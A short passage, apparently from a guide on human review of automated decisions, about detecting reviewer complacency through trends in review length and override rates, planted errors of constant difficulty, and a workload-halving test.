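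Changes over time are often more informative than a single figure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A falling override rate could mean that reviewers have become less attentive or that the system has improved. Planted errors of constant difficulty help to distinguish the two, since a better system doesn't make them harder to catch.

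If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the organisation should first halve their workload for a week and repeat the test. If they then catch most of the errors, they had too little time, and more training would have wasted money. If they still miss most of the errors, the organisation should check whether they know how to do the job without the system.
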